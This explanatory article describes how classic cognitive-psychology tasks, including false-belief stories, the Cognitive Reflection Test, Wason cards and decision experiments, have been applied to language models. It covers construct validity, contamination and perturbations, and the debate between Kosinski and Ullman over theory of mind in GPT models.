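# Classic cognitive-psychology tasks applied to large language models

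## What the tasks measure in people and how they are given to a model

Since the early 2020s, researchers have given large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, short tasks that psychologists designed to study human thought: stories about mistaken beliefs, trick arithmetic problems, logic puzzles with cards, and analogies between strings of letters. In one story, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and reads the label, so she should believe the bag contains chocolate. Michal Kosinski had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, complete a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag, and it put a probability of 99% on "chocolate". Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made the bag transparent so that Sam could see the popcorn, and GPT-3.5 still put 95% on "chocolate". The model seems able to work out what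 another person believes in the first version but not in the second. Interpreting either result requires knowing what the task measures in people and what changes when a model takes it.

### Why the tasks are short and artificial

Psychologists deliberately make these tasks artificial. A short story or puzzle lets them hold everything constant except one inference, so a particular wrong answer suggests a specific error in reasoning.

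Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task in 1983. A child watches a character put an object in one place and leave, and then watches someone else move it. The experimenter asks where the character will look for the object. The correct answer is the old place, and a child who names the new one has answered from her own knowledge instead of the character's belief. The task measures theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people and to predict behaviour from them. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, place its development between the ages of four and six. An experimenter can add a true-belief control, in which the character stays and watches the move. The places and objects are the same, so a child who passes the control but fails the original task has probably not failed because of limited vocabulary.

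In other tasks, most of the information comes from the errors. Each problem in the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) has one tempting wrong answer. Someone who gives that answer probably stopped at their first thought, while someone who gives a different wrong number more likely made an arithmetic mistake.

In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a printed colour word, which either agrees with the ink or conflicts with it. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave a text version to 54 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download and run) and compared the results with published human data. People's accuracy fell from 97.6% when word and colour agreed to 92.5% when they conflicted. The models' average fell from 92.6% to 55.5%, and on the conflicting trials they answered with the distracting word 37.6% of the time, against 4.2% for people. Describing the models'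 Stroop effect as "human-like" would be accurate about its direction but would leave out how much larger it is.

Inferring the process behind an error also depends on what psychologists already know about people. People sometimes solve a task with a strategy the experimenter didn't anticipate. But Ivanova (2023) points out in *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* that the strategies available to a person and to a language model need not be the same. A task design that rules out the human strategies may therefore leave others available to the model.

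### Constructs and the evidence for them

Psychologists use the popcorn story to measure something that influences a person's answer but that nobody can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called this a construct: "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Belief attribution and reflective thinking are both constructs in this sense.

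There is usually nothing to check a task score against. An employer who uses a test to predict job performance can later compare the scores with job performance. Theory of mind has no comparable measure, so a researcher has to argue from a pattern of evidence. Cronbach and Meehl illustrated this with an imaginary test whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to support using the test to predict sweating. But if someone calls the test a measure of proneness to anxiety, someone else could argue that it measures academic ambition, and more evidence is needed to decide between them. In the example, the scores also correlate .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, which makes the ambition interpretation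 hard to defend.

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the intended construct. The profession's current rulebook is AERA's *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing (2014 Edition)*, which the American Educational Research Association publishes with the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. Under the Standards validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores, for a stated use, and never to the test as such. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research with language models, builds on the same principle. The Standards sort the evidence by source, and four of the sources matter for the cases here:

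- Content: the items cover the ability. A test of moral reasoning that contains only runaway-trolley dilemmas leaves out most of morality.
- Response process: people reach their answers in the way the interpretation assumes. A pupil who applies a drilled procedure that fits only the items on the test has not shown mathematical reasoning.
- Internal structure: answers that should go together do. A questionnaire for five personality traits should produce five clusters of answers.
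- Relations with other measures: scores rise and fall with the things theory connects them to, as in the anxiety example.

(A fifth source, the consequences of using a test, matters more in schools and hiring.)

Researchers have looked for some of this evidence in models. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested relations with other measures in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, giving 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The scores correlated with one another roughly as theory predicts. But when the same models wrote reference letters and recommended neighbourhoods to people moving house, the sexism and racism scores did not predict biased behaviour and in some cases correlated negatively with it. Hou and colleagues tested internal structure by checking whether tasks that psychologists group together, such as three tests of working memory,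 predict one another's scores in an unseen family of models. The psychological groups had no reliable advantage over random groups of the same size.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard test sets for language models, from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, meaning that a test measures what it is meant to measure.

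### How a model takes the test

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words (one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness"), and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The experimenter writes the instructions, story and question into a single text, the prompt. There are two main ways to get an answer from the model.

One way to give a model a false-belief task is to stop the story mid-sentence and compare the probabilities of the words that would answer the question. Ullman, following Kosinski's procedure, ended the story with "She believes that the bag is full of" and compared the probabilities of "popcorn" and "chocolate". This gives a graded result without anyone having to interpret a reply, but the result depends on the wording of one sentence. Ullman also tested the same belief with a second ending, in which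 Sam is delighted with her find and the text stops at "She loves eating". With the transparent bag, the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 58% and "chocolate" 36% for this ending.

The other way is to score what the model writes. *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, a 2025 study of executive functioning in language models, divides earlier work into studies of explicit output and studies of implicit signals such as token probabilities. Jung and colleagues chose written answers because earlier comparisons had found them more reliable than first-token probabilities on multiple-choice items. Scoring written answers is prone to error, though. In the false-belief stories of Hou and colleagues, 238 replies contained no location that the scoring rules could extract, and all of them were counted as wrong. Many researchers now use a second language model as the scorer, but Ivanova warns that items that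 are hard for the model under test may be hard for the scorer too.

Written answers also vary by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt yields nearly the same answer each time. At higher temperatures, it draws tokens at random, picking more probable ones more often. Hou and colleagues set the temperature to zero and took one response per step. Jung and colleagues left each model at its default setting and ran everything five times. A temperature of zero gives the most repeatable results, but Lin observes that it may be the least typical of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

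Treating a thousand completions of one prompt as a thousand participants is a statistical error. Lin lists it among the threats to valid conclusions because it makes confidence intervals far too narrow. Unlike participants, who each bring a different history to the task, the completions all come from one distribution. Drawing more of them gives a more precise estimate of the model's response to that one story but doesn't show how it would respond to another, so a large number of completions cannot make up for a small number of stories.

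Some tasks no longer measure the same thing when a model receives them as a prompt. In a digit-span test, people hear a list of digits and repeat it from memory, but a model can read the list in its prompt. The models that Hou and colleagues tested got 75.0% right on forward lists of nine digits, compared with 32.7% for people. On lists of three digits to be repeated backwards, the models got 61.1% right and people 96.1%. Since the models could read the digits, neither of their scores measures memory capacity, and Hou and colleagues do not treat them as measures of it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) describes the same compromise in tests where each move depends on the last. A model keeps no record between calls, so the experimenter must supply the past moves, which removes the memory component from the test.

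The last distinction is between models that answer at once and reasoning models, which developers train to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before the answer. With a reasoning model, the probability of the first word after the story is of little use to an experimenter, because that word usually begins the reasoning, not the answer. The extra steps can also change the result. In the n-back task, people see letters one by one and report whether the current letter matches the one two places earlier. Some letters are lures, which appeared recently but in the wrong place. People accepted true matches 36.7 percentage points more often than lures, while the average model's difference was 4.8 points. Only three of the 54 models did better than people on this measure, and they were the three that Hou and colleagues ran with intermediate reasoning. Three small models are weak evidence for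 a general rule, but they are enough reason to check which kind of model produced any given result.

### Contamination and three kinds of changed item

Psychologists can usually assume that a child has never seen the false-belief task, but a language model has trained on a large part of the public internet, including psychology papers, textbooks and the test items printed in them. When the training data contains test items or close copies of them, which is called contamination, the model can answer correctly from memory without using the ability being tested.

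Ivanova's case study is the Winograd Schema Challenge of 2012, a set of fewer than 300 handwritten items. Each item asks what a pronoun refers to, such as what is too small in "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small." By 2020 models were over 90% correct, partly because they used shortcuts, which are ways to reach the right answer without the ability being tested. When Elazar and colleagues removed the first half of the sentences, leaving nothing to reason about, models still chose the right noun more often than chance. Shortcuts can work on items that are new to the model, while contamination means that the training data included the item or something close to it. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, and outsiders cannot check closed models for contamination because the developers do not release the training data.

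The obvious remedy is to write new items, but this helps only if they differ enough from the old ones. A model that has memorised the trophy sentence may well complete the same sentence about a prize. Researchers therefore also use perturbations, which are small changes to a task that should leave it equally difficult for anyone who has the tested ability. There are three kinds of perturbation, and failure means something different for each.

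Surface changes, such as rewording an item, reordering its options or altering its punctuation, leave the correct answer the same, so the model's answer should not change either. Jung and colleagues found their 17 models acceptably consistent when they rephrased questionnaire items or swapped a colon for a question mark, but much less so when they reversed the order of the answer options. Since even careful rephrasing can shift a meaning, they also gave both wordings to 150 people in the United States and used their consistency as the standard. Lin reports that Oh and Demberg reversed many of the moral preferences an earlier study had found in GPT models just by relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Ullman accidentally found that an extra space before one sentence of the transparent-bag story changed the model's preferred word from "popcorn" to "chocolate" in the "loves eating"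 version. When a surface change alters the answer, the measurement is unstable, which casts as much doubt on the model's passes as on its failures.

Some minimal changes reverse the correct answer, so the model has to respond to them. Changing "small" to "large" in the trophy sentence moves the answer from the suitcase to the trophy, and if Sam's bag is made transparent, she no longer believes the label. A model that has learned only what usually follows such a story will give the old answer with confidence. Unaltered stories can't expose this, however many are used, because a model that follows the rule "Sam believes the label" passes all of them. The weakness of the method is that the altered words may add an auxiliary demand, something the task requires besides the tested ability, such as knowing that Sam can see what is inside a transparent bag.

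The third kind keeps the problem but changes the rules. In the ordinary alphabet, if abc becomes abd, then ijk becomes ijl. An experimenter can print an alphabet in an invented order and set the same problem in it. These are called counterfactual tasks, and they protect well against contamination because few texts can contain the answers for a newly invented alphabet. They are also the hardest kind to match to the original in difficulty. Finding the next letter in an unfamiliar order takes searching and counting that the ordinary alphabet doesn't require of people or models, so a drop in a model's score is hard to interpret until people have tried the same version.

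## GPT-3 and twelve textbook vignettes

Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a battery of classic experiments and analysed its answers as if it were a participant. Models were already scoring above people on most standard benchmarks, and Binz and Schulz hoped that these experiments would reveal how a model reached its answers. GPT-3 gave sensible answers to the textbook version of a problem but strange ones after a small change of wording, a pattern that later studies kept finding. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) calls the study the founding paper of "machine psychology".

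They used Davinci, the most powerful of the four GPT-3 models OpenAI then offered. It has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For the vignettes, they set the temperature to zero.

### Six right answers and six familiar mistakes

The twelve vignettes cover decision-making, the search for information, deliberation and causal reasoning.

| Vignette | Question | GPT-3's answer | Correct? |
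|---|---|---|---|
| Linda | Is an outspoken philosophy graduate more probably a bank teller, or a bank teller and active feminist? | Teller and feminist | No |
| Cab | How probable is it that the cab in an accident was blue? | 0.4 | Yes, roughly |
| Hospital | Does a large or a small hospital have more days with over 60% boys? | About the same | No, the small one |
| Toma | Which question best finds out why a boy is late? | The better question in both versions | Yes |
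| Medical test | Which test best tells two diseases apart? | The less informative test | No |
| Wason cards | Which cards test the rule "if a vowel, then an even number"? | A and 7 | Yes |
| CRT (three items) | Price of a ball, time to make widgets, growth of lily pads | The tempting wrong answer each time | No |
| Blicket | Which of two objects turns on a machine? | The right one | Yes |
| Allergy | Which flowers must go to prevent sneezing? | The right ones | Yes |
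| Pills | Could a man still have died without one of his two pills? | Right in all four cases | Yes |

GPT-3 answered six of the twelve vignettes correctly, and Binz and Schulz classed all twelve answers as human-like. The preprint (Binz and Schulz, 2022) has the same counts and also includes the full prompts.

GPT-3 did better than most people on the cab problem, in which 85% of a city's cabs are green, 15% are blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time identifies a cab as blue. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would call 12 of the 15 blue ones and 17 of the 85 green ones blue, so the chance that the cab was blue is 12 in 29, or about 41%. People commonly ignore how rare blue cabs are and answer close to 80%.

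Binz and Schulz counted an answer as human-like if it was correct or if it was a mistake that people often make, so the finding that all twelve answers were human-like is weaker than it sounds. Where a question had only those two options, they added a third that was neither. In the Linda problem, the third option was that she belongs to the NRA, the American gun-rights organisation. Picking at random among Linda's three options would produce a "human-like" answer two times out of three. The CRT answers are better evidence, because GPT-3 had to produce a number itself and gave the tempting wrong one every time. A larger study, *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, found the intuitive answer in 80% of a later GPT-3 model's replies. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), which put sixteen psychology questions to GPT-4 and three models from 2024,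 sorts answers more clearly into rational, human-like and other, so a correct answer does not count as a resemblance to people.

Binz and Schulz themselves raised the other difficulty, contamination, meaning that GPT-3's training data may have included these problems. Papers about such famous problems usually give the common mistake along with the correct answer. Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023) took up the point in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models*, noting that a human-like answer could come from processing that resembles people's or from repeating what people have written.

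### Four altered vignettes

Binz and Schulz then altered four of the vignettes, gave them to GPT-3, and judged its wrong answers to be unlike the mistakes people make. They had designed the changes to confuse the model, so the four failures do not show how often GPT-3 fails in general. They report no human answers to the altered versions, so their judgement rests on what psychologists know about errors on the originals.

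A modified version of the cab problem kept the story but asked for the probability that the cab was black. GPT-3 answered 0.2. Only green and blue companies operate in the city, so the answer should be zero or close to it. People who get the original problem wrong rely on the witness and neglect the proportions of cabs, but they still choose between the two colours in the story. The witness's error rate is also 0.2, so GPT-3 may have taken the number from the text.

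Changing only the order of the Wason cards, from A, K, 4, 7 to 4, 7, A, K, changed GPT-3's answer from "A and 7" to "A and K", although the order doesn't affect the solution. A and 7 need checking because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. Most people choose A and 4, the cards that match the terms of the rule. Neither logic nor this habit leads to K, which matches neither term and can't break the rule whatever is on its other side. In the preprint's version of the prompt, each card has a number on one side and "a colored patch" on the other, which doesn't fit cards showing letters. If GPT-3 received that wording, its correct first answer looks even more like recall of a famous problem.

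For the CRT, they changed one word of the problem so that it read "The bat costs $1.00 more than the bat." GPT-3 still answered that the ball costs $0.10. People who give that answer to the original have subtracted $1.00 from $1.10 without checking the result. In the altered version there is nothing to calculate, because a bat cannot cost more than itself, and a careful reader would object. This is the weakest of the four cases because someone reading quickly could take the second "bat" for a misprint and give the usual wrong answer to the original problem.

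The last change moved the pill problem to a machine. In the original, pills A and B can kill and pills C and D cannot, and GPT-3 correctly answered that a man who took A and D could still have died without D. In the new version, red and green objects make a box sound, while blue and yellow ones do not. GPT-3 wrongly answered that a box with a green and a yellow object on it would have stayed silent without the yellow one. It next answered that a green object alone would make the box sound. When a third question asked why the green object alone did not work, it answered that the box makes no sound with only a green object on it. People also make mistakes on questions about what would have happened, but here GPT-3 contradicted itself about a fact given in the story. However, the third question presupposed this mistake, and people sometimes accept false presuppositions too.

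In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that any claim of human-likeness must be judged against responses from actual people, because researchers' expectations of what people will answer can be well off. They gave items from nine AI benchmarks to 117 participants, who agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time on average.

### Tasks generated trial by trial

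Binz and Schulz concluded that the vignettes could not show whether GPT-3 was reasoning or repeating its training data. They turned to experiments in which a program writes the prompt and, in tasks with several trials, adds each choice and its result to the text. The exact prompts are then new to the model, and researchers can analyze a long run of choices with the same statistical methods that psychologists use on people. The experimental designs are not new, however. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) points out that training data contains detailed descriptions of classic experiments, including their expected results.

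**Gambles.** GPT-3 chose between two gambles in over 13,000 problems. Binz and Schulz measured its regret, which is the average payoff of the better gamble minus that of the gamble it chose. Davinci, the largest model, did better than chance but worse than people. The three smaller GPT-3 models did no better than chance.

They also tested six biases from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. Each test compares the choices in carefully matched problems. GPT-3 showed three of the biases:

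- the certainty effect, a preference for a guaranteed amount over a gamble worth slightly more on average;
- the framing effect, a change of preference when the same outcomes appear as losses instead of gains;
- overweighting, in which the step from 1% to 2% matters more than the step from 41% to 42%.

GPT-3 did not show the isolation effect (splitting a gamble into stages changes people's choices) or magnitude perception (the difference between $10 and $20 matters more to people than the difference between $110 and $120). Binz and Schulz also report that it did not show the reflection effect, the human tendency to avoid risk when facing gains and seek it when facing losses. Their article describes this tendency backwards.

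One problem offers a choice between a certain $2,400 and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the preprint, GPT-3 chose the gamble with a probability of 20%. Removing a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options leaves a 34% chance of $2,400 against a 33% chance of $2,500. GPT-3 then chose the $2,500 option with a probability of 39%. A consistent chooser would have no reason to shift, because the same thing was removed from both options.

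Results on other pairs of problems make the count of three look less exact. GPT-3 chose an 80% chance of $4,000 over a certain $3,000 with a probability of only 28%, but when the same amounts were losses, it chose the gamble with a probability of 69%. This shift is in the direction of the reflection effect, which Binz and Schulz report as absent. These problems also follow Kahneman and Tversky's well-known originals, so contamination is a concern for this part of the battery too.

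In the horizon task, presented as a casino game, a player chooses repeatedly between two options with noisy payouts. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, which reveal either two payouts from each option or three from one and one from the other. The player then has either one free choice or six. With six left, it can be worth trying the less familiar option, because the player can use what they learn in later choices. People do this more often when they have more choices left, which is called directed exploration. Their choices also become noisier, which is called random exploration. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) confirmed both effects in pooled data from 1,392 people.

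GPT-3 scored better than people, with an average regret of 2.72 against 3.24. But the number of choices left had no detectable effect on how often it tried the less familiar option or on how noisy its choices were. It tended to repeat the option it had seen more often. Binz and Schulz attribute this partly to its training, since a phrase that has just appeared in a text is likely to appear again. Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level performance from human-like behaviour, and here GPT-3 outperformed people without using the human strategy. It beat people in eleven of twelve versions of the prompt, though turning the casino into an investment story (with the original option labels) made it avoid the less familiar option more.

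In the two-step task, a player chooses a spaceship to planet X or planet Y. The ship reaches the chosen planet 70% of the time and the other planet 30% of the time, and there the player trades with one of two aliens for a chance of treasure. Suppose the player picks X, lands on Y and finds treasure. Someone who repeats whatever choice was rewarded will pick X again, which psychologists call model-free learning. Someone who has learned how the spaceships work will switch to Y, because that ship is more likely to return to the planet with the treasure. This is called model-based learning, and people use a mixture of the two.

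Over 200 runs of 20 rounds, GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its choice after finding treasure by accident, and more likely to repeat it after an accident without treasure. Both changes fit model-based learning. When a story about a travelling musician replaced the spaceships, the first change appeared again, but the second was too small to distinguish from chance. The preprint notes a tension with the CRT, where GPT-3 gave the intuitive answer all three times. Binz and Schulz had grouped both tasks under "deliberation", but GPT-3's results suggest deliberation only on the treasure task, which is a reason to doubt that the two tasks measure a single construct in the model.

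The last experiment, a causal task, tests whether GPT-3 can distinguish observing a variable from changing it. A barometer reading helps predict the weather, but pushing the needle to "rain" by hand does not. GPT-3 read which of three substances, A, B and C, were present in each of 20 wine casks, along with information about what causes what. It then estimated how many of 20 new casks would contain C.

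In one version, A causes both B and C. Finding B in a cask is therefore evidence of A and C, but adding B by hand is not. In the other version, B causes A and A causes C, so C should be equally likely whether someone finds B or adds it. People's estimates follow this logic. GPT-3's estimates were mostly right in the first version, although it failed to lower its estimate of C when B was absent. It gave the same estimates in the second version, so it had evidently not used the causal information. Binz and Schulz concluded that its correct answers in the first version were probably accidental.

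### Shiffrin and Mitchell's commentary

Binz and Schulz suggested that GPT-3 failed at directed exploration and causal reasoning because it had learned passively from text, and they recommended letting models interact with the world. None of their experiments tested that explanation. In *Probing the psychology of AI models*, a commentary in the same journal, Shiffrin and Mitchell (2023) called the study an admirable first step but wanted the results to explain why GPT-3 succeeded and failed when it did. They conceded that this was a lot to ask, since behavioural scientists have used such experiments on people for over a century and still have much to learn.

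They did not take GPT-3's response to the reordered Wason cards as proof that it differs from people, whose answers also depend on context, "but perhaps not in the same ways". They saw a clearer difference in how people can work through the problem. Someone with time and motivation might imagine turning over each card and consider what it would reveal, keeping the possibilities in working memory, which GPT-3 lacks. Reasoning models have since narrowed that gap because they can write out the possibilities before answering.

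The causal task comes closest of any in the battery to what Shiffrin and Mitchell wanted. Its two versions identify the information that GPT-3 failed to use. The altered vignettes show that something went wrong but leave several explanations open, including memorised answers, sensitivity to word order and a misleading question.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have rerun the whole battery on models from 2025 or 2026. There are no known results from these models on the four altered vignettes, the two-step task or the wine casks, so the evidence on newer models comes from related tests.

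*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the bias-related errors that earlier studies found on classic cognitive tests. In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all outperformed people on a modified Wason task in English and Hebrew. But correct answers to the original vignettes are even harder to interpret now than they were in 2022, because Binz and Schulz's prompts, including the altered ones, have been public since then and may be in the training data of newer models.

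Biases can still appear in other settings. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) measured confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, in models that can run searches. The effect was 42 percentage points in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 showed no detectable effect. Whether a language model shows this bias therefore depends on the model.

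Binz has continued to compare models with people. The title of his 2026 preprint with a large group of colleagues is also its conclusion: *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (cited in *mini-psych-agent*, 2026). Post-training is the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into an assistant.

The closest follow-up to the horizon task is *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025), which also used repeated choices between uncertain options. Letting models reason before each choice increased their directed exploration. Their directed exploration reached the human level when the payouts stayed stable, but the models still explored less effectively than people when the payouts changed over time.

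## False-belief stories and the eight alterations that reversed the result

Psychologists mainly use two kinds of false-belief task. Wimmer and Perner's original, with the moved object, is called the unexpected transfer task. Perner, Leekam and Wimmer added the unexpected contents task in 1987. In one version, an experimenter shows a child that a crayon box contains Smarties, then asks what someone who has seen only the closed box will think is inside. The right answer is crayons. Sam's bag of popcorn with the "chocolate" label is a written version of the contents task.

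The two tasks differ in how the false belief arises. In the transfer task, the owner's belief was once true but is now out of date, while in the contents task, misleading packaging makes the person's belief false from the start. Passing both tasks is therefore better evidence that a child understands false beliefs than passing one of them twice.

Still, a child could pass both by assuming that the person in this kind of story is always wrong. Researchers use true-belief controls to catch this, and children do sometimes fail them. Huemer and colleagues described such a "true belief" error in children aged four to six in 2023. A failure on the original tasks is ambiguous too. In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) point out that success probably also depends on executive function, meaning control over one's own attention and responses. They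 add that the task covers only beliefs, not emotions or intentions.

### Kosinski's first study

In February 2023, Kosinski reported in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* that GPT-3.5 solved 93% of his false-belief tasks, about as many as nine-year-old children. He saw no sign that its developers had deliberately built in the ability, and suggested that it had emerged as a by-product of learning language.

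Research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote 20 new stories of each kind to reduce the risk of contamination. In the best-known transfer story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves, then John comes back. GPT-3.5 completed three sentences about each story. One tested the facts ("The cat jumps out of the"), and two tested the character's belief. One of the belief sentences was indirect and concerned where John will look for the cat. Kosinski included it because a model might take the word "thinks" in the direct one as a hint that John is mistaken. Each story also had a reversed version with the locations or contents swapped, so a model had to complete six sentences correctly to solve one task.

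GPT-3.5 solved all 20 transfer tasks and 17 of the 20 contents tasks, or 92.5% overall. A GPT-3 model from January 2022 solved 70%, which Kosinski compared to the performance of seven-year-olds. Models with up to 6.7 billion parameters solved practically none.

He also tested the simpler explanation that GPT-3.5 just responded to how often each word appeared. When he shuffled the words of the popcorn and cat stories 10,000 times each, GPT-3.5 gave the correct set of three answers only 3% and 11% of the time, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Word counts are therefore an unlikely explanation. But shuffling also destroys the plot, so the test cannot show whether GPT-3.5 had reasoned about Sam or recognised a familiar kind of story.

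In a second check, which is harder to dismiss, Kosinski revealed the cat story one sentence at a time and added a scene in which Mark moves the cat while John is watching. GPT-3.5's probability that John would look in the basket fell from 80% to 10%, then rose again when John put the cat back, so the model was not simply naming the place where John had last put the cat. But this was only one story. None of the 40 scored tasks had a separate true-belief control, and a model that treated every character as mistaken could have earned the same 93%.

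Kosinski accepted that GPT-3.5 might have used some unknown pattern in language to pass the tests, but he argued that this would cast doubt on the tests themselves.

### Ullman's eight alterations

Ullman used Kosinski's procedure to test GPT-3.5 on four altered versions of the popcorn story and four of the cat story. In each altered version, the character no longer has a good reason for the original false belief. The table shows the probability GPT-3.5 assigned to the word that fits the *unaltered* story. That word is correct in the two unaltered rows and wrong in all the others. The direct sentences contain "believes" or "thinks", and the indirect ones are about what Sam loves eating or where John or Mark will look.

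| Version | Word | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popcorn story, unaltered | chocolate | 99% | 82% |
| The bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% | 78% |
| A trusted friend has told Sam about the popcorn | chocolate | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | chocolate | 87% | 63% |
| Cat story, unaltered | basket | 98% | 98% |
| The containers are transparent | chest | 94% | 90% |
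| The cat is on the containers instead of in them | basket | 97% | 74% |
| Mark has phoned John about moving the cat | basket | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark | basket | 99% | 54% |

GPT-3.5 preferred the wrong word in 15 of the 16 altered cases, all except the indirect sentence about the transparent bag. In several cases the alteration made almost no difference. In one, a friend tells Sam to ignore the label because the bag contains popcorn, and Sam believes her, but the probability of "chocolate" in the indirect sentence fell only from 82% to 81%.

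The version in which Sam cannot read differs slightly from the others because she has no information about the contents. "Popcorn" would be a guess, but GPT-3.5 was clearly wrong to give "chocolate" a probability of 98%. In the fourth version, Sam put the popcorn in the bag herself, so she would have to forget what she had just done to believe her own label. Ullman noticed that the order of events had a strong effect across the versions he tried. GPT-3.5 was especially likely to go by the label when reading it was the last thing Sam did.

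In the first altered cat story, a glass chest and a clear plastic box replace the basket and the box. The errors continued even when Ullman added that John looks carefully around the room. In the second, the cat sits on top of the basket and then on top of the box, and John looks around when he returns. Ullman allows that a model could fail this one because it handles the word "on" badly. In the third, Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat, and John believes him. GPT-3.5 made similar mistakes when John phoned Mark and asked him to move it.

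The last alteration needs the least new knowledge. The events are almost the same, but both men come back, and the unfinished sentence is about Mark, who put the cat in the box. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to Mark thinking that the cat is in the basket. It would give this answer if it had learned that characters in such stories look in the wrong place. One flaw in this version is the statement that neither man knows what happened in the room while they were away, which could suggest that someone moved the cat again. That might explain some uncertainty about where Mark will look, but it hardly explains a 99% probability for the basket.

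Ullman discovered the effect of an extra space when he corrected a result. An earlier version of his paper reported that GPT-3.5 failed both sentences about the transparent bag, but the prompt had two spaces before "Sam finds the bag". With the extra space, "chocolate" got 53% in the indirect sentence and "popcorn" evidently got 39%, though the paper labels both figures "chocolate". With a single space, "chocolate" got 36%.

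An invisible typing error therefore moved a probability by 17 percentage points. When the model is this sensitive, a result such as 54% for where Mark will look is inconclusive. The results for the direct sentences are more reliable, because GPT-3.5 gave the wrong word a probability of at least 87% in all eight.

Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than an average success rate. He chose not to turn his alterations into a benchmark. He wrote that a model could train on a large set of such stories and pass without anyone finding out what it had learned.

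### Sixteen prompts per task

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), Kosinski replied to Ullman and presented a stricter test. The version published in PNAS (2024) has the same title and main results.

His first objection was that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 stories. A few failures do not show how often a model fails, and they cannot prove that it lacks an ability. His second was that a model may fail for reasons other than a lack of theory of mind. He gave the example of an intelligence test that underprivileged children failed because they did not know what a "regatta" was. Similarly, GPT-3.5 might fail the transparent-container stories because it does not understand transparency.

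The first objection is right about frequency, since Ullman's hand-written examples don't establish a failure rate. The second is reasonable, but transparency appears in only two of the eight alterations, so it can't explain why GPT-3.5 ignored the friend's advice or answered the question about Mark incorrectly.

The stricter test measured what Ullman's examples could not. Kosinski revised the original 40 stories after comments from reviewers and gave each one three true-belief controls:

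- In the contents tasks, the character looks inside the container, the label is correct, or someone tells the character what the container holds.
- In the transfer tasks, the character sees the move, someone tells the character about it, or the object ends up back where it started.

The task had eight stories: the false-belief story, the three controls and a reversed version of each. For each story, a model had to complete one sentence about the facts and one about the character's belief. It solved the task only if it completed all 16 prompts correctly.

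The revisions also removed some hints. The original cat story ended by stating that John did not know what had happened while he was away. The new version ends with John coming home and wanting to play with the cat, so the model has to infer what he knows. The sentences about belief no longer contain "believes" or "thinks". For example, Sam calls a friend to say that she has found a bag full of something.

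GPT-3.5, which the new paper calls GPT-3-davinci-003, had solved 90% of the original tasks by that paper's count. It solved 60% of the revised tasks, and 20% once the controls were included. A newer model, ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, also solved 20%, the January 2022 model solved 5%, and smaller and older models solved none. GPT-4 solved 95% of the original tasks and 75% on the full test (95% confidence interval 66% to 84%). It solved 90% of the contents tasks and 60% of the transfer tasks.

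Kosinski's own controls supported Ullman's view of GPT-3.5. Most of the model's earlier successes had not shown that it could tell a false belief from a true one. GPT-4's result was much stronger.

Guessing cannot explain it. A model that picked one of two words at random would complete all 16 sentences correctly once in 2<sup>16</sup>, or about 65,000, tasks. If every sentence had the same chance *p* of a correct answer and errors were independent, GPT-4's score would mean

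*p*<sup>16</sup> = 0.75, so *p* = 0.75<sup>1/16</sup> ≈ 0.982.

GPT-4 would need to be right on about 98.2% of the sentences. By the same calculation, a model that solves 20% of the tasks would need to be right on about 90.4%, so the large gap in tasks solved corresponds to a difference of less than eight percentage points in sentence accuracy.

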